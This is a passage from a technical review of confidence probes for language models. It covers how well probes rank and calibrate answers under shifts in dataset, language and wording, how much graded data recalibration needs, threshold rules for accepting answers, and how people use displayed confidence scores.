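*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of probes under such shifts. It covers more than 2,000 probes, each trained on 1,800 examples. Ranking is measured with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are discarded. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three question sets with short answers. The probes in the table are small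 neural networks that read the average hidden state over the answer. The last column shows the results of ranking answers by the probability the model gave to the whole answer, which needs no training.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
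| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat the answer probability only on the dataset it was trained on. With longer answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the answer probability was no better than chance. These long-answer results depend heavily on how answers are graded. When a language model judged the answers, the probe kept 24% to 42% of its original score.

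Linear probes trained on each dataset separately still worked well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correctness differs between datasets. A probe trained on one dataset therefore uses the wrong direction on another.

They also tried a score that relies more on answer probability the further a hidden state lies from the training data. For Llama's short answers, it reached 0.57 in the three most distant settings, the same as answer probability alone. Relying less on the probe in these settings is useful, but it doesn't restore the probe's own ranking.

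### How many graded answers each repair needs

A random sample of graded answers from the new setting can distinguish a loss of calibration from a loss of discrimination. If the average score no longer matches accuracy but AUROC2 has not dropped, correcting the scores by a constant should fix most of the problem. If AUROC2 has dropped, the probe needs to be retrained on new data or replaced.

A hundred answers are enough for a rough diagnosis. In the Probe B example with 40% accuracy, the average uncorrected score is 0.61. The sample's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mismatch would be obvious. AUROC2 would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish 0.786 from 0.5 easily, but not from 0.72. A constant fitted to the same hundred answers would have a standard error of about 0.25, which would typically leave the average score about 4 percentage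 points off.

A precise check needs more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, use the example of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.77 and the outcome rate is 43%, values not far from those of a typical probe.

| Quantity to estimate | Patients needed | Target precision |
|---|---|---|
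| Area under the ROC curve | 347 | Interval 0.1 wide |
| Ratio of observed to expected outcomes | 423 | About 5 percentage points either way in the outcome rate |
| Calibration slope | 949 | Interval 0.3 wide |

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. These figures are for checking a model rather than correcting it, but confirming that a correction worked requires a check of about this size, on answers that were not used to make the correction.

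The repairs differ in how many numbers they estimate. Adding a constant takes one, Platt scaling takes two, and refitting a linear probe takes one for each entry of the hidden state, often thousands. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a formal way to choose among such repairs. The method first tests whether a refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original and, if so, whether a simpler update would be enough.

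*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting and this testing procedure never beat the simple recalibrations, and often needed substantially more data to do as well. Simple recalibration is therefore a good choice when the ranking still holds after the change, but it can't restore a ranking that has been lost.

*RAGScope* (2026) reports how refitting on different numbers of graded examples affects a detector of unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents. The detector uses a few features of the text, not hidden states. When trained on other sources, it had an average AUROC of 0.466 on a new source, worse than the 0.644 of a simple untrained score. Refitting it on examples from the new source raised the AUROC to 0.639 with 25 examples, 0.665 with 50, and 0.685 with 200. A probe with thousands of weights would probably need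 more examples, although 160 questions were enough for the simple difference-of-averages probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, its ECE was 0.81 and its accuracy 13.8%, and choosing a new threshold raised accuracy to 86.8%. But reversing every original decision would have given 86.2%, so the improvement is almost no evidence of whether the probe's ranking survived. The paper also warns that using the same labels for the repair slightly lowers accuracy when the base rate has not changed.

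With enough graded data, the base-rate correction can also help diagnose gaps, because any gap left after correcting with the true base rate must have another cause. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) did this for a predictor of whether coding agents will finish their tasks, using agents the predictor had not been trained on. For most agents, the remaining gaps were similar. For success predictions on GPT-5-mini, however, a median gap of 14 percentage points remained, and it persisted when Cao varied the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

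### From English to nine other languages

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, tested what happens to a probe when only the language changes. They machine-translated 3,000 competition maths problems from English into nine languages, keeping the formulas intact, and sampled five answers per problem and language from each of eight model configurations. A linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted the share of the five answers that would be right. They kept all ten versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data.

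Success rates varied enormously. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the test problems in English, 63.0% in Chinese and 14.5% in Swahili.

They compared three training regimes, with 2,100 problems per probe in each. The figures are averages over the nine languages other than English:

| Training problems | AUROC2, Qwen3-4B | ECE, Qwen3-4B | AUROC2, mean of 8 | ECE, mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 in English | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.697 | 0.095 |
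| 210 in each of ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| 2,100 in the language tested | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.746 | 0.032 |

On average, the English probes kept about 80% of the same-language probes' advantage over chance in AUROC2, but their ECE was three times as high. Because AUROC2 was calculated separately for each language, a probe could not score well just by assigning lower confidence to answers in Swahili, the harder language, than to answers in Chinese. One exception to the average was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting, where the English probe lost nearly half of the advantage, with an AUROC2 of 0.603 against 0.690 for same-language probes.

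This looks mostly like the first kind of failure, yet recalibration helped surprisingly little. Platt scaling lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099. Paganelli and colleagues also recalibrated English-trained probes that use Qwen3-4B's hidden states to predict whether each of the eight configurations will succeed. Their mean ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.084, although ECE rose for one configuration. Probes trained on all ten languages had a mean ECE of 0.040.

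The likely reason is that they fitted one curve per model to all nine languages together. If only the base rate had changed, Qwen3-4B's scores would need a constant of −0.39 for Chinese and −2.70 for Swahili, and no single curve can include both. The experiment shows that recalibrating on a mixture can leave every part of it miscalibrated, but not that recalibration is inadequate, because a separate constant for each language might have done much better.

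Training on all ten languages deals with this directly, because the probe can learn to detect the language from the hidden state and adjust its confidence level to match. This training also improved AUROC2 within languages for all eight configurations, which adding a constant to the scores could not have done. It came close to the performance of the same-language probes while using 210 problems per language, compared with their 2,100. The study covers only maths and machine-translated text, so results could differ for questions that people write in their own language.

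### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra and colleagues changed the wording instead. They took 500 questions from a medical licensing exam, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook prose, as a patient would put them, as a clinician's shorthand notes, and as slangy internet posts. They trained probes on the textbook versions and tested them on 100 held-out questions in all four styles. The figures are averages over four models:

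| Style | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 from the textbook style to the other three when the best layer for each style was chosen on the test data. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops between 0.080 and 0.160.

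Half the answers were correct in every style, so the rise in ECE comes from a shift in the scores, not a change in base rate. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. These thresholds are noisy, since each comes from 200 statements with many scores near 0 or 1. The formula based on base rates would have changed nothing here, and Saerens and colleagues' method would have done harm by treating low scores on colloquial text as a sign of more wrong answers.

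Isotonic regression worked well on textbook prose and badly on patient and colloquial text. A curve fitted to 100 patient-style examples should do better than 0.318, so Mishra and colleagues probably fitted the curves to textbook answers only. If so, the figures show that both the probe and the recalibration curve failed to transfer.

Training on an equal mixture of the four styles, with the same total number of examples, recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles. It lowered AUROC on textbook prose by at most about 0.03.

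Testing the probes on other exams lowered AUROC more than rewording did. It fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, to between 0.52 and 0.60. But it fell by only 0.03 when probes trained on one set of medical specialties were tested on others, which suggests that the way an exam's questions and wrong answers are written matters more than their subject.

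Part of the drop between exams may come from the rewriting. The language model tended to make correct answers longer, and a classifier that used only word count had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on the exam's original answers, where length barely predicted correctness, AUROC averaged 0.653. The main probes scored about the same on the MMLU questions, so losing the length cue could explain the entire drop there, but not the larger drop on MedMCQA.

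### After validation on one benchmark

A single benchmark can't show whether a probe's probabilities will stay calibrated on other material. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on two unfamiliar news sources, but its ECE more than tripled on one of them. Anyone who wants to use the scores as probabilities on new material should first check their calibration on a graded sample of it, separately for each language or kind of text that matters.

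The ranking holds up better when only the language or style changes, with average losses of 0.05 to 0.10 in these two studies. The ranking can largely disappear when the dataset or task changes. A second benchmark is therefore informative only if it differs from the first in the same way that real use will. Of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training.

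A researcher who chooses the probe's layer by its score on one benchmark could also easily pick a layer that works poorly on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues found that most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but the last layers did much worse than the middle ones on unfamiliar data. Both the multilingual and the medical results suggest spreading a fixed number of labels over varied material instead of collecting them all from one source.

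The model's own output probabilities are not always a safe alternative either. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that three confidence signals based on the answer's first token had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on two question sets, but 0.45 to 0.47 on a harder set of medical questions. Reversing the scores didn't help, because an AUROC that close to 0.5 means the order is nearly random.

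## Deciding when to trust an answer

A program that uses a confidence probe has to turn each score into an action, such as showing the answer or sending it to a person. How much calibration and discrimination matter depends on the action and on how serious a mistake would be.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and rejecting an answer earns nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it earns, on average,

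p − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake costs as much as a right answer gains, 0.8 if it costs four times as much, and 0.99 if it costs 99 times as much. Applying the rule to the 1,000 answers of the running example gives these totals:

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Threshold | Probe A | Probe B, raw | Probe B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
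| 1 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 | 480 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0 | −180 | 0 |

When L is 1, Probe A's score of 0.70 is above the threshold, so the program accepts every answer and earns 700 points minus 300, or 400. It also accepts every answer with raw Probe B, for the same total, because even the lower score of 0.60 is above the threshold. Only 40% of the answers with that lower score are right. Recalibration lowers their score to 0.40, so the program rejects these 400 answers and avoids losing 80 points.

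When L is 4, both versions of Probe B accept the same 600 answers, so recalibration makes no difference. When L is 12, the raw score of 0.95 is high enough for acceptance but the true success rate of 90% is too low. The program therefore loses 180 points with the raw scores, whereas it would have lost none by rejecting every answer.

Miscalibration therefore does harm only when the threshold lies between a score and its true success rate. ECE can be a poor guide to this harm because it averages over all the scores. Probe B's 20-point error in the lower group does no harm at a threshold of 0.80, while its 5-point error in the upper group does a lot of harm at 0.92. Discrimination limits the possible benefit of using the scores, so Probe A can never do better than accepting or rejecting every answer. Calibration near the threshold determines how much of the possible benefit is achieved.

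A developer who knows L and has graded answers can also choose a threshold without probabilities, by trying every threshold on those answers and keeping the one that gives the best total result. This works for any score that ranks answers well, but the developer has to repeat the search whenever L changes. With calibrated scores, the developer can adjust the threshold without a new search.

The threshold is higher if a rejected answer still has some value. If a person can always supply the right answer for a deduction of c points, checking earns 1 − c points, and the program should accept an answer only when p exceeds 1 − c/(1 + L). When L is 4 and c is 0.4, the threshold is 0.92 instead of 0.80. Checking all 1,000 answers would then earn 600 points, while a program that trusted raw Probe B's score of 0.95 would earn 540.

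### A fixed threshold on real questions

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a setup close to this example. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a program showed each answer only if the answer's estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t. Apart from the units, this is the same rule with L = t/(1 − t). They used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, so a wrong answer lost about 1.9 or 5.7 times as many points as a right answer earned.

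They took P(True), the model's own probability that its answer was true, and recalibrated it on 500 other questions with a method like Platt scaling. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 graded examples. This "selector" is much larger than a linear probe, but it does the same job. The figures combine both thresholds:

| Signal | AUROC2 | Answers shown | Wrong among those shown | Average score |
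|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Recalibration turned a loss into a gain without changing the order of the answers. But at the stricter threshold, the recalibrated program showed only two of the 2,000 answers, because P(True) could rarely identify an answer with more than an 85% chance of being right. The selector showed 20.9% of the answers at that threshold, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Refitting the curve for P(True) on the selector's 8,000 examples did not help, so the selector's advantage came from better discrimination rather than more labels.

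All three signals lost points on a second question set, NQ-Open, where showing no answers would have earned zero. The selector averaged −0.012, although its AUROC2 of 0.787 was slightly higher than P(True)'s on the trivia questions. Terven and colleagues had reused the recalibration curve from the trivia questions, and such curves often fail when the base rate shifts. At the threshold of 0.65, 46% of the answers shown were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. Part of the loss came from strict grading. After a person reviewed a sample of the answers, the selector's average rose to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

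### Reviewing the lowest-scoring answers

Many users have a fixed amount of time for checking and can't quantify the harm from each mistake. They can start with the lowest-scoring answers and stop when time runs out, which requires discrimination but not calibration. Someone with time to check 200 of the 1,000 answers would find 120 of the 300 mistakes with Probe B, compared with 60 on average with Probe A.

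Calibration does matter for estimating how many mistakes remain. Here, 180 of the 800 unchecked answers are wrong. Probe B's recalibrated scores imply exactly 180 mistakes, but its raw scores imply only 110.

An accuracy-coverage curve shows the trade-off for every amount of checking. The researcher accepts answers in order from the highest score to the lowest and plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share accepted (the coverage). Probe A's curve is flat at 70%. Probe B's stays at 90% up to a coverage of 60%, then falls to 77.5% at a coverage of 80% and to 70% when the program accepts everything. A perfect probe's curve would stay at 100% up to a coverage of 70%, where the right answers run out. The areas under the three curves are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95.

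*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that the area under such a curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination and not calibration. Cacioli's abstention test kept the most confident half of each model's answers, so it measured one point on each model's curve.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives more of the curve for two models, a Qwen model and Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. It ranks answers by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two favorite options. These are the error rates among the accepted answers:

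| Model and language | All answers | Top 80% | Top 60% | Top 40% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 38.6% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 63.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

A clinic that could tolerate a 10% error rate could use Qwen for about a fifth of the English questions but, at the coverages in the table, for none of the Arabic ones. A reader couldn't tell this from an AUROC2 value alone. The Arabic and English questions come from different exams, so the gap between languages may be partly due to differences in the questions.

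The area under the curve also rises with the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can appear to have a better confidence signal. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents three models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, corrects for this by subtracting the part of the area that accuracy explains. After this correction, the largest model ranked its errors best, despite a higher ECE. When each model dropped the least confident 20% of its decisions, accuracy on the rest was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%, from smallest to largest model. The paper still advises setting thresholds on graded data from the application.

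*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many right answers a user must give up to avoid wrong ones. It simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC2 of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC2 of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

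These percentages depend heavily on the simulated scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal curves with equal variance, meeting the same target would mean rejecting about 94% of the right answers at an AUROC2 of 0.71 and 46% at 0.85. AUROC2 summarizes the whole ROC curve, but performance at a strict target depends only on the end where scores are highest. Probe B, with an AUROC2 of 0.786, can't reach an error rate of 5% at all, because 10% of its highest-scoring answers are wrong. A user with a strict target should therefore compare probes at that target.

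### Does the probe add anything to output confidence?

A probe may also find errors that the model's output probabilities miss. Carmichael (April 2026) tested this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* with linear probes trained to find tokens that a model predicts worse than its output confidence suggests. On ordinary text, the probe and the output confidence each flagged 20% of the tokens. A token was an error if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave the median token, so half of all tokens counted as errors.

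Across six models, the probe alone caught 12% to 15% of the errors. The probes also transferred to three question-answering sets without further training. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, they caught 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors without help from output confidence.

The probe caught only slightly more of the errors that output confidence missed than random flags would have. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, output confidence caught about 35% of the errors when each method flagged 20% of the tokens. A random 20% of tokens would include about a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13.0% of all errors. The probe caught 14.9%, a margin of 1.9 percentage points. When each method flagged 10% of the tokens, the margin was 2.7 points.

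Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question-answering sets, so those results don't show that the probes did better than chance. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probes were close to chance, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.50 and 0.57. Anyone able to use two sets of flags should also try placing them all on the tokens with the lowest output confidence, which requires no probe.

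### When errors are rare

Suppose a model gets 1% of 10,000 answers wrong, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers, along with 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 14% of the flagged answers are wrong, so a reviewer has to check about seven of them to find one mistake. If 30% of the answers were wrong, a probe with the same two rates would flag 2,400 wrong answers and 350 right ones, so 87% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

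The probe is still useful, because only 0.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 1% of all answers. Whether that justifies 495 false alarms depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If the program withholds every flagged answer, it gives up 495 right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 495/80, or about 6.2, times as much harm as a right answer does good. For half the flagged answers to be wrong, the probe would have to catch the same 80 mistakes while flagging only 0.8% of the right answers instead of 5%.

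ECE is almost uninformative in this setting. If 1% of answers are wrong, a probe that scores every answer 1.0 has an ECE of 0.01 but finds no mistakes. AUROC2 can also be falsely reassuring because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. The flagging probe considered here, which gives only the scores "flagged" and "not flagged", has an AUROC2 of 0.875 whether 1% or 30% of the answers are wrong. Researchers should therefore report the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, at the base rate expected in use.

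Calibration is also hard to check when mistakes do great harm. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold for trusting an answer is 0.99, and the program has to distinguish a 99% chance of being right from a 98% chance. Among 1,000 graded answers with a true success rate of 99%, about 10 would be wrong, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. The more harmful a mistake is, the more accurate the probabilities near the threshold must be, and the fewer graded errors there are to check them against.

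### Choosing between models

When two models answer the same question, a program can pick the answer with the higher estimated chance of being right. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of being right for both models. If one model's probe gives 0.75 to answers that are right 60% of the time, and the other's gives 0.70 to answers that are right 70% of the time, the program will pick the answer that is less likely to be right. Each probe could still rank its own model's answers well, so neither probe's AUROC2 would show the problem.

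Sending a fixed share of questions from a cheap model to a stronger one requires only discrimination. If the stronger model were right 80% of the time on any group of questions, sending it the 400 questions Probe B scored low would raise the number of right answers from 700 to 860. Sending it 400 at random would raise the number to 740. The real gain would probably be smaller, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. Deciding how many questions to send also requires calibration, because the decision depends on each model's chance of being right and the stronger model's extra cost.

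Routing takes the least compute if the program decides before the first model answers, but confidence tends to be less reliable at that point. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. On maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC2 was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. The paper concludes that confidence stated beforehand is too unreliable to use alone for routing. A probe may do better than stated confidence before the model answers, as Kale found.

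*Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used meta-d′ to choose between two image classifiers. For each image, a learning algorithm received both models' confidence and each model's meta-d′ over 100 recent images. It picked a model, received feedback on whether the answer was right, and adjusted its later choices. After 1,000 images, accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher than the better model's in each pair. At an earlier checkpoint, one pair did slightly worse than its better model. For models that handle both images and text, the differences ranged from zero to 1.8 points.

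It is unclear how much meta-d′ contributed to these gains, because the main comparison is with single models, and an algorithm that used only the two confidence scores might have done as well. The images had more than two possible labels, and Trinh and colleagues calculated meta-d′ from confidence and correctness alone, so it probably measured ordinary discrimination, as it does when researchers relabel open-ended answers. The estimate is also noisy because it comes from a window of 100 images. Finally, the algorithm is given the correct answer after every image. In most uses nobody supplies that answer, and if it were available, a confidence score would be of little use.

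### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could also tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

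Wang and colleagues then applied the acceptance rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table gives results for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
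| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, but each still scored below zero, which is what a program that never answered would score. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from answering less often rather than from picking out the right answers.

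Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-nano have nearly the same ECE, but the rule works far better for GPT-5-nano. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.91. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was usually well below that, so its overconfidence rarely led to an answer. Gemini-3-Flash often stated confidence above the threshold. It lost more points because of its miscalibration near the threshold, even though it had the larger area under its accuracy-coverage curve (0.53 compared with 0.18).

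Training may not solve the problem easily. Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions it answered by only about 2 percentage points. The reduction was about the same in models whose training reward had ignored the threshold. These were short training runs on one model, and the models in the January study are no longer the strongest available. For now, it is safer to have a program apply the threshold to a signal that has been tested on graded answers.

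### Showing a number to a person

People combine a displayed score with what they already believe rather than applying a fixed threshold to it. They may also learn from experience how far to trust the score.

The best evidence that discrimination helps people decide when to trust an answer comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025). In the study, 110 people watched moving dots and judged which of four colors was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the correct color after each trial.

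| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. The AI in the last row was less accurate but helped as much as the best of the others, because people could tell when to ignore it. But much of the improvement came at AUROC2 values that few probes reach. Raising AUROC2 from 0.50 to 0.76, a typical value for the probes in earlier sections, added only 2 points. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people.

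People can also correct for miscalibration if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was either well centered, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong).

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
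|---|---|---|
| Well centered | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated scores as with well-centered ones. They had in effect recalibrated the scores themselves. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who were given them never learned how.

Calibration still matters for ordinary users. In the first ten trials, people accepted 62% of the wrong answers from the overconfident AI, compared with 48% from the well-centered one. They improved because they learned immediately whether each answer was right, but people who ask a chatbot for facts usually don't get that feedback. The scores also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, so the pattern was much easier to learn than it would be with a real probe.

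Calibrating the displayed number may not be enough to change people's decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave participants predicted chances of rain or loan repayment and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not make participants' decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely.

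Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating a forecast did not bring people's decisions into closer agreement with it, but adding a correction based on prospect theory did. Prospect theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the study's formula, a calibrated 80% would appear on the screen as about 94%. Reported trust was the same whichever version people saw. Decisions that agree more closely with a forecast aren't necessarily better, though, and a user who took 94% literally would be misled. The original forecasts were also only mildly miscalibrated, which left little for calibration to improve.

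*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes another reason calibration can fail to help. It cites a study in which confidence scores were equally useful whether or not they were calibrated, and a theoretical explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. People often have information that the AI lacks. Answers scored 0.70 may be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the user also finds them plausible and 40% when the user has doubts. To support good decisions, the scores would have to be calibrated separately for each level of user confidence. A developer would need data on what users believed as well as graded answers to do this.

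*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with computers, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question, which a confidence probe does not provide, increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Which property should come first?

Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration deserves more attention. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families. They regard AUROC as "less useful for deployment" because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences.

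That objection is correct for fixed thresholds, because an automated system that must act, ask or stop needs a number it can compare with the harm a mistake would do. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's main example supports the case for discrimination. They describe two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose errors are flagged over the one whose errors look the same as its right answers. These models differ in discrimination, but both could be perfectly calibrated, the second in the same way as Probe A. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated, yet they also call it a calibration failure when a model hedges on every response.

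Yona and colleagues recommend "prioritizing discriminative measures over calibration". They argue that researchers can already get well-calibrated confidence from language models, but that the models may lack the information to separate their errors from their knowledge. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, likewise argue that discrimination will be critical for helping people judge when to rely on AI advice. The case for putting discrimination first is strong when choosing a probe, since calibration is usually easier to repair afterwards. It is weaker for a system already in use, where a change in the questions can make a previously suitable threshold harmful.

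Some evidence suggests that discrimination and calibration are harder to separate than this. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict 25 clinical conditions. When calibration was worse for patients who had a condition, rejecting the least confident predictions helped less or even made the results worse. This is only a correlation, but it has a plausible explanation. Confidence in such models is usually measured by how far the predicted probability is from 0.5. If the probabilities for a rare condition are all too low, some patients who have it are confidently predicted not to, which changes the order of the confidence scores. A probe that directly estimates the chance of being right doesn't have this problem.

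The results of Terven and colleagues allow a rough comparison of better calibration and better ranking on one task. Recalibrating P(True) raised the average score by 0.099, and replacing it with the better-ranking selector added another 0.018, about a fifth as much. Most of the first gain, however, came from no longer showing answers that lost points, which the program could also have achieved by showing no answers and scoring zero. Compared with showing none, recalibrated P(True) gained 0.024 and the selector 0.042, about three-quarters more.
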